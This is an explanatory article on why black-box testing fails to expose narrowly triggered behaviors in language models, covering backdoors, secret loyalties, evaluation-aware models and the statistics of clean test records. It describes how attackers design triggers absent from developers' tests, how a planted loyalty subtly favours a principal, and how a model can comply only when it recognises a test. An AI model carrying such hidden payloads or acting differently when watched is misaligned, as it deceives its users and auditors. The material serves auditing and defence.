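# Why black-box behavioral testing misses narrowly triggered model behaviors

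## What a narrow trigger is and what an outside tester can see

A narrowly triggered behavior is something a language model does only when its input meets a particular condition, such as a certain phrase, date, topic, person or situation. On all other inputs the model answers as its users expect. Most people who want to know whether a model has such a behavior can only send it inputs and read its outputs, which is called black-box testing. If no test input meets the condition, the tester sees nothing bad, just as they would with a model that has no hidden behavior.

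### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The prompt contains the user's question and usually also standing instructions from the company that runs the service, the earlier part of the conversation, and any documents or messages that the software attaches. Any part of the prompt can change the answer.

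The software then writes the answer by random sampling. It draws one next word according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the word after that. The temperature setting controls how often it draws a word other than the most likely one, which at temperature zero is almost never. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs, so one good answer doesn't show a tester that the others will be good.

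The probabilities come from a neural network, which has many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are the model's weights. A training algorithm adjusts them when the model makes mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, so developers do not write them by hand. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the public release of models, describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behavior. Anyone who has the file of weights has the model, but nobody can yet list its behaviors by reading the numbers.

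The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) distinguishes between pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from very large amounts of data, mostly from the internet, and fine-tuning, the later rounds of training that refine its ability to do the intended tasks. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a general text predictor into a helpful assistant. Someone with access to the training data can use the same procedure to add a behavior the developer never wanted.

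### Triggers, payloads and loyalties

The condition in the input is the trigger. What the model does when the trigger is present is the payload.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, notes that a trigger phrase can be an ordinary readable expression or a string of random characters. A trigger can also be an abstract feature of the text, such as its style or syntax. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to detect hidden behaviors in text-processing models, calls this a dynamic trigger and a fixed word or phrase a static one. With a dynamic trigger, a letter in the style of an old legal deed might set off the payload even if no particular word appears in all such letters.

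A trigger can arise by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that current systems do worse in languages that are less common in their training data, so the language of a prompt can act as a trigger that nobody planned. A backdoor is a trigger and payload that someone put into a model on purpose, usually by adding training examples in which the trigger appears and the payload follows. An accidental trigger and a backdoor can look exactly alike from outside, but an attacker can pick a trigger that no tester would think to type.

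A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular party, which researchers call the principal. The principal might be a government, a company or a single executive. The definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* requires that operators, auditors and users not know of the loyalty. "Loyalty" here describes a pattern in the model's behavior and does not imply that the model has feelings.

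Authors disagree on whether a secret loyalty has a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne reserve their most serious category, the "sophisticated" secret loyalty, for models that work toward an attacker's goals across many situations with no specific trigger. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* also identifies the most worrying version as one that needs no password and pursues its hidden goal all the time. Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger, who built test models of this sort, treat a secret loyalty as a special kind of backdoor that appears when a pre-specified condition is present. The two usages are compatible if that condition can be as loose as "a good opportunity has come up".

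### From a fixed phrase to a broad condition

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place these behaviors on a spectrum from fixed backdoors to general secret loyalties. Toward the general end, more circumstances can trigger the behavior, and the attacker specifies less of the payload in advance.

Suppose a model has a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed payload. It answers normally unless a prompt contains the words "seven blue teapots", in which case it replies only "The ferry leaves at noon". Anyone who types the phrase sees the payload at once and can repeat the test. Lamerton and Roger built a similarly simple backdoor to compare with their other models. Its trigger was a sentence complaining about a sunset, and its payload was a declaration of love for a politician.

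An example at the broad end is a model with a hidden disposition to help Pellworth, a fictional tea merchant. Nobody specified when or how the model should help. When a user asks for birthday present ideas for an aunt, a Pellworth tin appears third in a list of five. When another asks for a Sunday walk, the route passes the Pellworth shop. When a journalist asks for a comparison of tea merchants, the model gives a fair one, since a journalist might notice a slanted answer. Any one of these answers would seem reasonable to a reader who saw it alone.

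*how secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the two by who decides the details. In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker specifies both the trigger and the behavior at training time. In a secret loyalty, the attacker specifies a goal, and the model works out from each context whether an opportunity exists, how high the risk of detection is, and what would help. Saying that the model "chooses" how to act means only that the action depends on the context and that no one fixed it beforehand.

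Lamerton and Roger's own models fall between these two ends. In the post that accompanies their paper, also titled *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, they describe combining activation conditions looser than a fixed phrase with a kind of payload that they defined in advance.

How hard it is to train a general loyalty into a model is unsettled. The LessWrong post's author expects it to take much more poisoned training data than linking a phrase to a response. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a large model already contains knowledge of who a well-known principal is and what that principal wants, so training only has to link a cue to that knowledge. The author agreed about the knowledge but maintained that the hard part is getting the model to pursue the goal reliably. Neither had run an experiment to settle the question.

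### A household and its agent

A hidden behavior can have higher stakes in a model that acts than in one that only talks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI agent as a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight. Suppose a personal agent handles 50 requests a day for one household, or 18,250 a year, and has access to the household's email, calendar and payments. Most of the requests are routine, such as moving a dentist's appointment, drafting a reply to the school or paying the water bill.

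One request counts as one input, however many steps the agent takes to fulfil it, and that input includes everything the agent reads along the way. If the agent opens a plumber's email in order to pay him, the email is part of the input and could contain a trigger that nobody in the household wrote.

### Who tests, and with what

The most obvious tester is the member of the household who owns the account. She can send the agent invented requests, repeat a request to see whether the answer varies, reword it, change a name or a date, and start a fresh conversation so that earlier turns do not influence the next answer. She can also test with her real names, accounts and correspondence, which a stranger could only imitate. She cannot see the weights and usually cannot see the company's standing instructions. The company may limit how many messages she sends, and it can log them. It may also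 change the model between her tests. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* notes that many systems receive continual updates after release, so the model she tests in March may differ from the one she is using in June.

Suppose several thousand owners compare notes on a forum. Together they can send far more prompts than one person, and more varied ones. They can also send the same prompt and compare the answers, which may expose a reply that only certain people receive, though sampling alone will make the answers differ somewhat. The group's weak point is private material, such as bank letters and medical appointments, which few members post.

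A hired auditor has paid time and software that can send prompts in bulk. Lamerton and Roger tested their own models with methods such an auditor might use. For each technique, they gave the model ten hand-written prompts and sampled three answers to each at a temperature of 0.8. Some prompts asked outright about a loyalty. In others, they wrote the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue. They also used Petri, an automated auditing program that plays a part in a long conversation with the model and scores the transcript. All of these methods are black-box. They also varied what the auditor knew over five levels, from only the fact that models can have hidden objectives to both the principal and the activation condition. An auditor with no tip-off about an unfamiliar model starts at or near the lowest level.

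Banerjee and Aarne contrast such behavioral probing with white-box auditing, in which analysts search a model's weights for malicious patterns. White-box auditing requires the weights, which are publicly available for many models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes open-weight models as ones anyone can download, and puts the best of them only several months behind the leading proprietary systems in capability.

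A tester who holds the weights can also do black-box testing on her own machine, with no message cap, company log or silent updates. Only hardware, electricity and time limit her testing. She can run one prompt ten thousand times and measure how often each answer comes up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts the use of open models outside monitored environments as a danger because it makes misuse harder to trace. The same privacy helps a tester, because she can give the model her actual letters and bank statements. She needs to know that the file she runs is the file she tested. Others can modify an open model and pass it on, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums, short codes computed from a file, to guard against swapped weights.

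### Three quantities and two populations

Three numbers determine how likely a single test is to expose a hidden behavior.

The trigger rate, q, is the share of inputs in a stated population that contain the trigger. Suppose the household agent's trigger is an email saying that a supplier has changed its bank details, and the payload is that the agent pays the new account without asking the owner, as it usually would. If two of the year's 18,250 requests involve such an email, q is 2/18,250, or about 1 in 9,100. A political slant that affects every answer on public affairs is at the other extreme. Banerjee and Aarne consider this kind of bias straightforward to detect, because evaluators can ask repeatedly about sensitive topics.

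The second number, r, is the chance that the payload follows when the trigger is present. Random sampling can hold it below 1, and so can imperfect training. Lamerton and Roger's three main models showed the planted behavior in about 70 percent of written conversations that met the condition, and less reliably in conversations that Petri improvised. Multiplying gives the firing rate p, the share of all inputs on which the payload appears:

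p = q × r

With r at 0.7, the household's p is about 1 in 13,000, which comes to 1.4 wrong payments a year.

The formula assumes that the payload never appears without its trigger, but real backdoors can misfire. Partway through training, Lamerton and Roger's sunset backdoor produced its payload on as many as 21 percent of inputs without the trigger, though more training reduced this to 1 percent. Even 1 percent would give the household some 180 stray payloads a year, and someone would notice. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has reason to train against misfires. Lamerton and Roger did this for their secret loyalties, using example conversations in which the condition was absent or the politician was a different one, and the model refused.

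The recognition rate, d, is the chance that a tester who sees the payload recognizes it as wrong. It is close to 1 for "The ferry leaves at noon" and close to 0 for the Pellworth tin in a list of presents, where only someone who compared a great many answers would notice the slant. Even professionals can struggle to interpret a bad answer. In the post version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger report that models without the loyalty sometimes gave similar harmful answers, so it was hard to attribute a bad answer from one of their smaller trained models to the loyalty. If the owner of the household agent would spot half of the wrong payments, the chance that a request picked at random from her year shows her the flaw is q × r × d, or about 1 in 26,000, and she needs more tests as that chance gets smaller.

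Each of these numbers depends on the population of inputs, which may be the test distribution that testers draw from or the use distribution that the model receives in real use. If a tester sends only general-knowledge questions and requests for poems, she will never include an email about a supplier's bank details, so q is zero in her test distribution no matter how many prompts she sends. A tester who suspects that the trigger involves payments can instead write only prompts about invoices, which makes q far higher in the tests than in the household's year.

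An attacker can exploit the gap between testing and deployment. Banerjee and Aarne sketch a backdoored coding agent that needs two triggers at once: signs of an American codebase and a second string, such as a company's name, that does not occur in the developer's internal evaluations. This makes q zero in the developer's tests but leaves it above zero for the target. The model can also widen the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment. If a payload appears only when the input does not look like a test to the model, its trigger rate is zero in every test the model recognizes.

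Ordinary use has the opposite problem. The household's 18,250 requests come from exactly the right population, but its members only glance at most results and check very few, so d is low for a typical request.

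## What a clean test record proves about rare behavior

A clean test record puts an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves. The bound depends mainly on the number of tests, and making it low enough to be useful for rare behavior takes more tests than most people would guess.

### From one test to many

Take a firing rate p, and suppose for now that the tester recognizes every payload she sees (d = 1). One input drawn at random then has a chance of 1 − p of looking fine. If she draws n inputs independently, all of them look fine with a chance of (1 − p)^n, so

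chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behavior occurs on 1 in 1,000 prompts, a hundred tests have about a 10 percent chance of triggering it, and a thousand tests have about a 63 percent chance. More than a third of testers who send a thousand prompts would never see the behavior, even though it takes a thousand prompts on average to appear for the first time.

Testers usually know n and want to learn about p. The standard approach is to discard every value of p that would have produced a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

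(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests, known as the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and ln 0.01 is about −4.6, so the bound is about 4.6/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors in a 1983 medical journal article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They took published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major blood vessel injury, and calculated how high the risk could still have been. The result ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

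The bound is a worst case and a poor estimate of the true rate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a single estimate, less than a seventh of the bound. The true rate could also be zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact version of the calculation that gives a lower bound as well as an upper one. When no harmful output has appeared, the lower bound is zero. A clean record is therefore consistent with a model that has no flaw and with one whose flaw appears at a rate just under the upper bound.

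The table shows how many clean tests would rule out a given firing rate, and how long the household from the earlier example would take to make that many requests at 50 a day.

| Firing rate p | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence | Household use equal to the 95% figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 60 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 1.6 years |
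| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 16 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 164 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 1,640 years |

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gets nearly the same figures for 1 in 1,000 (2,996 and 4,606) from a slightly more cautious approximation. Ordinary software has faults as rare as the behaviors in the lower rows. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

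A small test set can still support claims about common harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how far a clean result on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, should shift a reader between two hypotheses, one with half the harm rate of the other. If the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence. If they are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, it is only 1.3 times as likely. At 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, the factor is 1.003, which is almost no evidence. Narrowly triggered behaviors are usually at the rare end of this range.

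### When the tester can miss what she sees

In practice, d is often below 1, and q × r × d then replaces p in the formulas above.

Suppose the trigger occurs in 1 of 100,000 inputs, the payload follows it 70 percent of the time, and the tester recognizes half the payloads she sees. Each test then has a 0.00001 × 0.7 × 0.5 chance of exposing the behavior, or 3.5 in a million. Dividing 3.0 by that gives about 856,000 tests, or 47 years of the household's requests. A tester who recognized every payload would need half as many, so better recognition can help as much as doubling the number of tests. Kaur similarly argues that once a fixed set of test prompts is as large as is practical, only stricter scoring can make a rare harm detectable.

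The household's own year of use is also a test. If all 18,250 requests really went well, the 95 percent upper bound on p, the chance of a bad action per request, is 3/18,250, or about 1.6 in 10,000. At that rate, the household would expect about three bad actions in the following year. If the owner would notice only half of them, her clean year bounds p × d, where d is the chance that she notices a bad action. The bound on p then doubles, which allows about six bad actions.

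The same calculation also gives the chance of a clean record when the error rate is known. The payment backdoor described earlier makes an average of 1.4 wrong payments a year, and the owner notices half. The chance that a given year contains no wrong payments is about 25 percent, and the chance that she notices none is about 50 percent.

### What to believe after a clean record

The rule of three identifies the rates that would make the clean record surprising, but it does not give the probability that p lies below the bound. To get that probability, a tester has to use the Bayesian approach, which starts with a belief about p, called the prior, and updates it on the evidence.

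The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, each value keeps a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n, the chance that it would have produced the clean record. The chance that the next m uses are also clean is the average of (1 − p)^m under those weights. The integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1 is 1/(k + 1), so

chance that the next m uses are clean = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

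When m equals n, this is almost exactly one half, so after one clean year the household has about even odds of another. It would need 19 clean years to have a 95 percent chance that the next year is clean.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same thing for conventional software, measured in hours of operation. With a flat prior on the failure rate, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failing. An observer with no other knowledge would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours to expect a median of another billion hours before the first failure.

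A uniform prior is implausible because it gives even odds that a model misbehaves on more than half of its inputs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that other priors meant to express ignorance give very different bounds when no failures have been observed. In an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, a new contrast agent for X-rays had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. Depending on the prior, the 95 percent upper bound on the reaction rate ranged from nearly zero to 1.8 percent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback preferred a prior based on real information. The old agent caused serious reactions in 1.5 patients per 1,000. If a doctor had been 95 percent sure beforehand that the new agent's rate was at most five times that, the bound would be 0.11 percent.

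With a strong prior, a short clean record can seem to justify high confidence in a program, but most of that confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini imagine someone who has tested a program for a thousand hours without failure and wants to conclude that its median time to failure is a million hours. They worked out which priors would allow this. In one of them, the observer gave the program a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours before the test began. The thousand hours raised that to 50 percent.

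Engineers can base a strong prior on experience with similar products, models that build up a system's reliability from that of its parts, mathematical proofs, or a history of small changes to a trusted design. Littlewood and Strigini examined each of these for complex software and found that none could support very strong claims. They note that experience is hard to apply because nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. Even if similarity is granted, experience supports only modest confidence. If a developer's last five models were all free of backdoors, the uniform prior gives the next one a 6 in 7 chance of being free of them too. That calculation also requires knowing that the earlier five were clean, which raises the same problem.

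For a language model, a strong prior would probably have to come from knowing who could edit the training data, whether anyone checked, and whether the file that runs is the file the developer built. An owner who can only chat with the model can't see any of this. An attacker also has a reason to make a tampered model look like untampered models from the same family, so resemblance to them is weaker evidence that a model is clean.

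Some testers can justify only part of a prior. For this situation, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the most pessimistic prior consistent with what the assessor can justify. Say she is 90 percent sure that the firing rate is at most 1 in a million and wants to show that it is at most 1 in 100,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the other 10 percent just above 1 in 100,000, because a clean record is weaker evidence against rates there than against higher ones. After a clean household year, her confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 rises from 90 percent to 91. About 15 clean years would raise it to 99.

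A single failure changes a tester's confidence much more than a single clean test does. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) includes priors under which no amount of clean running after one failure can restore the required confidence. Part of the earlier confidence came from the possibility that the software had no faults, and a failure rules that out. Similarly, a tester who has reproduced a payload once knows the model is capable of it, and a thousand good answers afterwards show only that the trigger is uncommon among her prompts.

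### Tests that resemble one another

The calculations above assume that tests are independent, but real test sets often contain groups of similar prompts, because rewording a prompt is faster than writing a new one. Suppose a tester writes ten versions of each of 100 prompts. If the trigger is a topic, either all ten versions of a prompt contain it or none do. She has 1,000 answers but only 100 independent draws, so if the behavior never appears, her 95 percent upper bound on its rate is 3 percent, rather than the 0.3 percent she might report.

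If the versions are only partly alike, the loss is smaller. Survey statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent tests as

effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If each family has ten prompts and ρ is 0.5, a thousand tests provide about as much evidence as 180 independent ones. The formula is rough when no failure has occurred, because the tester then has to guess ρ from what she knows about her prompts.

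Dependence is common in conventional software too. Salako and Zhao describe systems whose inputs move into a region that causes failures and stay there for a while, and programs whose internal state is corrupted after one failure, making the next more likely. An agent could have both problems. A dispute with a builder might produce five emails about changed bank details in one week and none for the rest of the year, and an agent that keeps notes on the household might carry a bad note from one request into the next.

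They also found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in the system and allows that test outcomes may be correlated, a long enough clean run will eventually lower her confidence. A reliable system produces very long clean runs, but so does an unreliable one if its outcomes come in long streaks and the tests happen to fall in a good one. She could at least have inferred from a few scattered failures that the streaks were short.

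### Asking the same question again

Sending one prompt many times measures r for that prompt but does not measure q. If the prompt contains the trigger and r is 0.7, one run has a 70 percent chance of showing the payload, and three runs have a 97 percent chance of showing it at least once. The payload will not appear even in ten thousand runs if the prompt lacks the trigger.

Repeating a prompt still helps, because a single answer is an unreliable guide to how a model handles it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 times on each prompt and treated the majority verdict as correct. A single sample matched that verdict 92.5 percent of the time, and three samples matched it 95 percent of the time. But some behaviors are too rare to appear in any practical number of repeats. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025)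 gives the example of an unsafe answer with a one-in-a-million probability for a given prompt, which ten samples would almost certainly miss.

A tester who is looking for an unknown trigger with a limited number of messages does better to send many different prompts than to repeat a smaller set. Suppose the trigger occurs in 1 of 10,000 inputs and produces the payload 70 percent of the time. If she sends 30,000 different prompts once each, she has an 88 percent chance of seeing the payload. If she sends 10,000 prompts three times each, the chance falls to 62 percent. When the trigger very rarely produces the payload, the two plans give her about the same chance, so using different prompts is still at least as good. Repeating a prompt becomes useful once she suspects it contains the trigger and wants to know how reliably it works.

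### Tests drawn from the wrong population

A bound from the rule of three applies only to the population the tests came from. Littlewood and Strigini say that any prediction from testing requires test cases that are statistically representative of the inputs in use. They add that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another.

Suppose an online forum collects 100,000 clean answers from owners of the same agent. That puts an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the overall failure rate. But only 1 in 1,000 of the prompts concerned an invoice, so the record includes just 100 invoice tests, and the upper bound for invoice requests is 3 percent. A small business owner who uses the agent for invoices a fifth of the time can conclude only that invoice failures affect fewer than 0.6 percent of her requests, a bound 200 times weaker than the overall one.

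Srivastava gives a physical example. Engineers test a self-driving car on data with very little snow, and a buyer then drives it in a region where it snows on nearly every trip. Srivastava also proved a limit on how well a tester can do in this position. Let ε be the trigger rate in the tests, δ the trigger rate in use, m the number of tests, and L the extra harm on a triggered input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the safe and unsafe models behave identically unless the trigger is present. Then any estimate of the risk in use will, for at least one of the two models, be off by an average of at least

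(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose every trip involves snow and snow always causes the harm, but snow appears in only 1 of 10,000 test inputs. After a thousand tests, the error is at least 0.23 on a scale where the true answer is either 0 or 1.

A tester who aims her prompts at a suspected trigger can learn much more from a clean result than one who picks prompts at random. Kaur illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose a probing procedure elicits harm from 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One clean run then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If unsafe models cause harm on 1 in 1,000 random prompts and safe models at half that rate, it would take about 4,400 clean random prompts to cut the odds as much. If the procedure elicited harm equally often from safe and unsafe models, a clean run would not help tell them apart. To build a procedure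 that separates them this well, the tester needs some idea of what the trigger is.

### Payloads that look like ordinary mistakes

Some triggers only raise the rate of a mistake the model also makes without them. Suppose a model normally writes code with a security hole in 19 percent of its answers, but in 27 percent when the prompt mentions a certain region. Researchers found a shift of about this size in code from a DeepSeek model. A tester can't tell from one flawed program whether the trigger caused the flaw, and has to compare the rates with and without the trigger.

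She collects n answers with the suspected trigger and n without. If the true error rates are p₁ and p₂, the difference between the two observed rates varies by chance with a standard error of

√( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

To limit false alarms to 5 percent, she reacts only when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A real difference of exactly that size would clear the bar only about half the time, since chance pushes the observed figure up as often as down. For an 80 percent chance of catching it, which statisticians call 80 percent power, the real difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in all. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

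n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Distinguishing a rate of 19 percent from one of 27 percent takes about 430 answers per condition, or 860 in total. The answers should also come from many different prompts.

Smaller studies can easily have too few cases to compare rare failure rates. *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models adapt to a user's state, counted failures of a minimum safety requirement under two sets of instructions and found 6 in 72 cases under one and 1 in 72 under the other. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time if the instructions made no difference, and the study did not claim that they did. By the formula above, distinguishing rates like these takes roughly 150 cases per condition, about twice as many as the study had.

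Testing many possible triggers further increases the number of answers needed. If a tester tries 100 topics and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each, she should expect about five false alarms from a clean model. The usual remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the 100 comparisons. This raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.5 standard errors, so each topic needs about 1,020 answers to keep the same power. She would need more than 100,000 answers in total to find a shift that she could have confirmed with 860 if she had known the topic.

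If she can't list candidate topics, she can only compare the model's overall error rate with that of a copy she knows to be clean. A trigger that occurs in 1 of 100,000 prompts and adds eight percentage points to the error rate on those prompts raises the overall rate from 19 percent to 19.00008 percent. To detect that difference with 80 percent power, she would need nearly four trillion answers from each model.

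## Proofs about testers who choose their own prompts

Calculations of what a clean test record shows assume that the tester draws prompts at random, but a good tester tries suspicious topics, follows up on odd answers and changes one word at a time. How much this helps depends on whether anything besides the trigger itself gives her a lead. Computer scientists have proved limits on what she can find without one, but they have also proved that a defender can sometimes succeed.

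### How large the search is

Suppose the trigger is a three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10,000^3, or 10^12, such phrases. A tester who tried one per prompt, at a thousand prompts a second, would need almost 32 years to try them all. At the household's 50 requests a day, it would take about 55 million years.

She could save time by putting many phrases in each prompt. A document of 100,000 words contains almost that many three-word sequences, so about ten million well-arranged documents would cover the list. But each extra word in the phrase makes the list 10,000 times longer, so a five-word phrase would make the search infeasible again.

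Hints about individual words would help the tester far more. If each correct word changed the model's answer slightly, the tester could try all 10,000 candidates for the first word, keep the one that made a difference, and repeat this for the second and third, using at most 30,000 prompts. But if the model answers exactly as a clean model would unless all three words are present, each wrong guess rules out only that one phrase, even if two of its words are correct.

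*What Response Marginals Miss*, a preprint by Hwang and Seok (2026), calculates how much a classifier's wrong answers can help a tester identify its trigger. It concerns image classifiers, which are programs that assign pictures to categories. The tester has a list of H possible triggers and knows that the classifier has one of them. If she learns only whether the payload appeared, she needs H − 1 queries in the worst case. But if the classifier's wrong answers also vary with its trigger, she can use them to rule out many candidates at once.

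Hwang and Seok built two sets of classifiers in which every trigger worked equally well and every query produced the same overall mix of answers. With 48 possible triggers, the best strategy needed 5 queries for one set and 15 for the other, compared with 47 if the tester got only yes-or-no answers. Testing classifiers that they trained to match the design took exactly these numbers of queries. For a trillion possible triggers, the same formulas give about 40 queries for the easier set and about 330 billion for the harder one.

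Real backdoors can give testers hints. Lamerton and Roger's sunset backdoor often misfired partway through its training, so a tester at that stage would have had plenty to follow up. Phrases other than the planted one may also work. Hwang and Seok count any working trigger as a success, because earlier researchers found that other patterns can set off the same backdoor. If a million of the 10^12 phrases worked, three million random guesses would have a 95 percent chance of finding one. An attacker can reduce this risk by training the model to ignore close variants of the planted phrase.

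### Two models that look alike

The previous section gave Srivastava's lower bound on the error of a tester who draws her prompts at random, when the trigger rate is ε in the tests and δ in use. The proof uses a method from the statistician Lucien Le Cam. A coin toss decides whether the tester gets a safe model or an unsafe one that behaves identically except on triggered inputs. The chance that none of her m tests contains the trigger is (1 − ε)^m. When that happens, the answers she sees are equally likely to have come from either model, so she can only guess.

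She still has to estimate the risk in use, which differs by δ × L between the safe and unsafe models, where L is the extra harm on a triggered input. If her estimate is below the midpoint when the model is unsafe, or above it when the model is safe, she is off by at least half that difference. Without evidence, she is on the wrong side of the midpoint half the time, so her average error is at least a quarter of the difference. Multiplying by the chance that she has no evidence gives the bound, (δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

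The factor of 4 makes the bound lower than it needs to be. Whatever number the tester reports, her error if the model is safe and her error if it is unsafe add up to at least δ × L. Without evidence, her average error is therefore at least half of δ × L, and the same argument supports a bound twice as high.

Suppose the trigger is the name of a company that has bought an AI agent. The name occurs in one of every million prompts in the developer's tests, but the company's standing instructions put it in every request its staff make, so ε is one in a million and δ is 1. If the payload always causes harm, L is also 1. After 100,000 tests, (1 − ε)^m is about 0.905 and the formula gives an error of at least 0.226, where the true risk is either 0 or 1. After three million tests the bound falls to about 0.012, because the tester has probably used a prompt containing the trigger by then. If the company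 tests the agent with its own prompts, ε is 1 and the bound falls to 0 after a single test.

A trained backdoor may change some answers on inputs without the trigger, and the theorem does not account for the evidence these changes give the tester. The theorem also covers only testers who keep drawing from the same test distribution. Srivastava notes that the theorem describes worst-case models and does not imply that typical models have hidden triggers.

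The paper is a single-author preprint, and its proof of a later theorem about inspecting weights still contains an abandoned calculation next to the calculation that replaced it. But the argument for the bound above is standard and short enough to check by hand.

### When the tester adapts

A tester who picks each prompt in light of earlier answers can leave the test distribution altogether. To limit her chance of finding the trigger, Srivastava's proof assigns the trigger to inputs at random. Every possible input gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the inputs scoring below ε contain the trigger. The scores are independent enough that learning the scores of m − 1 inputs reveals nothing about the score of the next. Each prompt she writes, however she chooses it, therefore has the same chance ε of containing the trigger, and m prompts have at most an m × ε chance of finding it. If ε is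 one in a million, 100,000 prompts have at most a 10 percent chance.

This is a general version of the search for a three-word phrase. Srivastava's lower bound on the tester's error is now

(ε × L / 4) × (1 − m × ε)

With the same numbers, the error is at least 0.000000225, about a million times smaller than before. The formula no longer includes δ, the rate in use, because a trigger scattered at random is on average no more common in real use than in the tests. If a model misbehaves on a random one in a million requests, a tester who reports a failure rate of zero is off by only one in a million. The household would meet such a trigger about once in 55 years.

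Srivastava therefore concedes that this construction cannot make δ much larger than ε. The gap can be large only if someone on the deployment side has information that the tester lacks.

An attacker therefore faces a trade-off. A trigger with a meaning, such as snow or a company's name, comes up naturally more often for some users than in general tests, but a tester can think of it. A meaningless string is almost impossible to guess, but users almost never type it by accident, so the attacker has to deliver it, for example in an email that the household's agent will read.

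The information can also come from the test itself, if the payload appears only when nothing in the input looks like a test. Santos-Grueiro's preprint *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026) proves a limit for this case. If two models with different underlying aims would produce the same distribution of answers under a given set of tests, no rule that uses only those answers can tell them apart. A clean result therefore narrows the possibilities to a group of models rather than a single one.

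To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The fine-tuned model complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signaled an evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one.

The proof nearly restates its premise, so the result depends on how reliably the model's inputs reveal that it is being tested. If the inputs don't reveal this reliably, some tests will look like real use, and the two models will differ on those. Santos-Grueiro also stresses that behavioral tests remain informative, since they can find violations and measure how well a model complies within the tested conditions.

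### Triggers protected by cryptography

An attacker who can deliver the trigger himself can make it far harder to find than a random phrase. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (FOCS 2022). In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the firm could have left itself a way to get any application approved by changing a few details in it.

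A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one appreciably better than chance. "Efficient" excludes any procedure whose running time grows too fast as the secret key gets longer, such as trying every key. The definition has a black-box and a white-box version.

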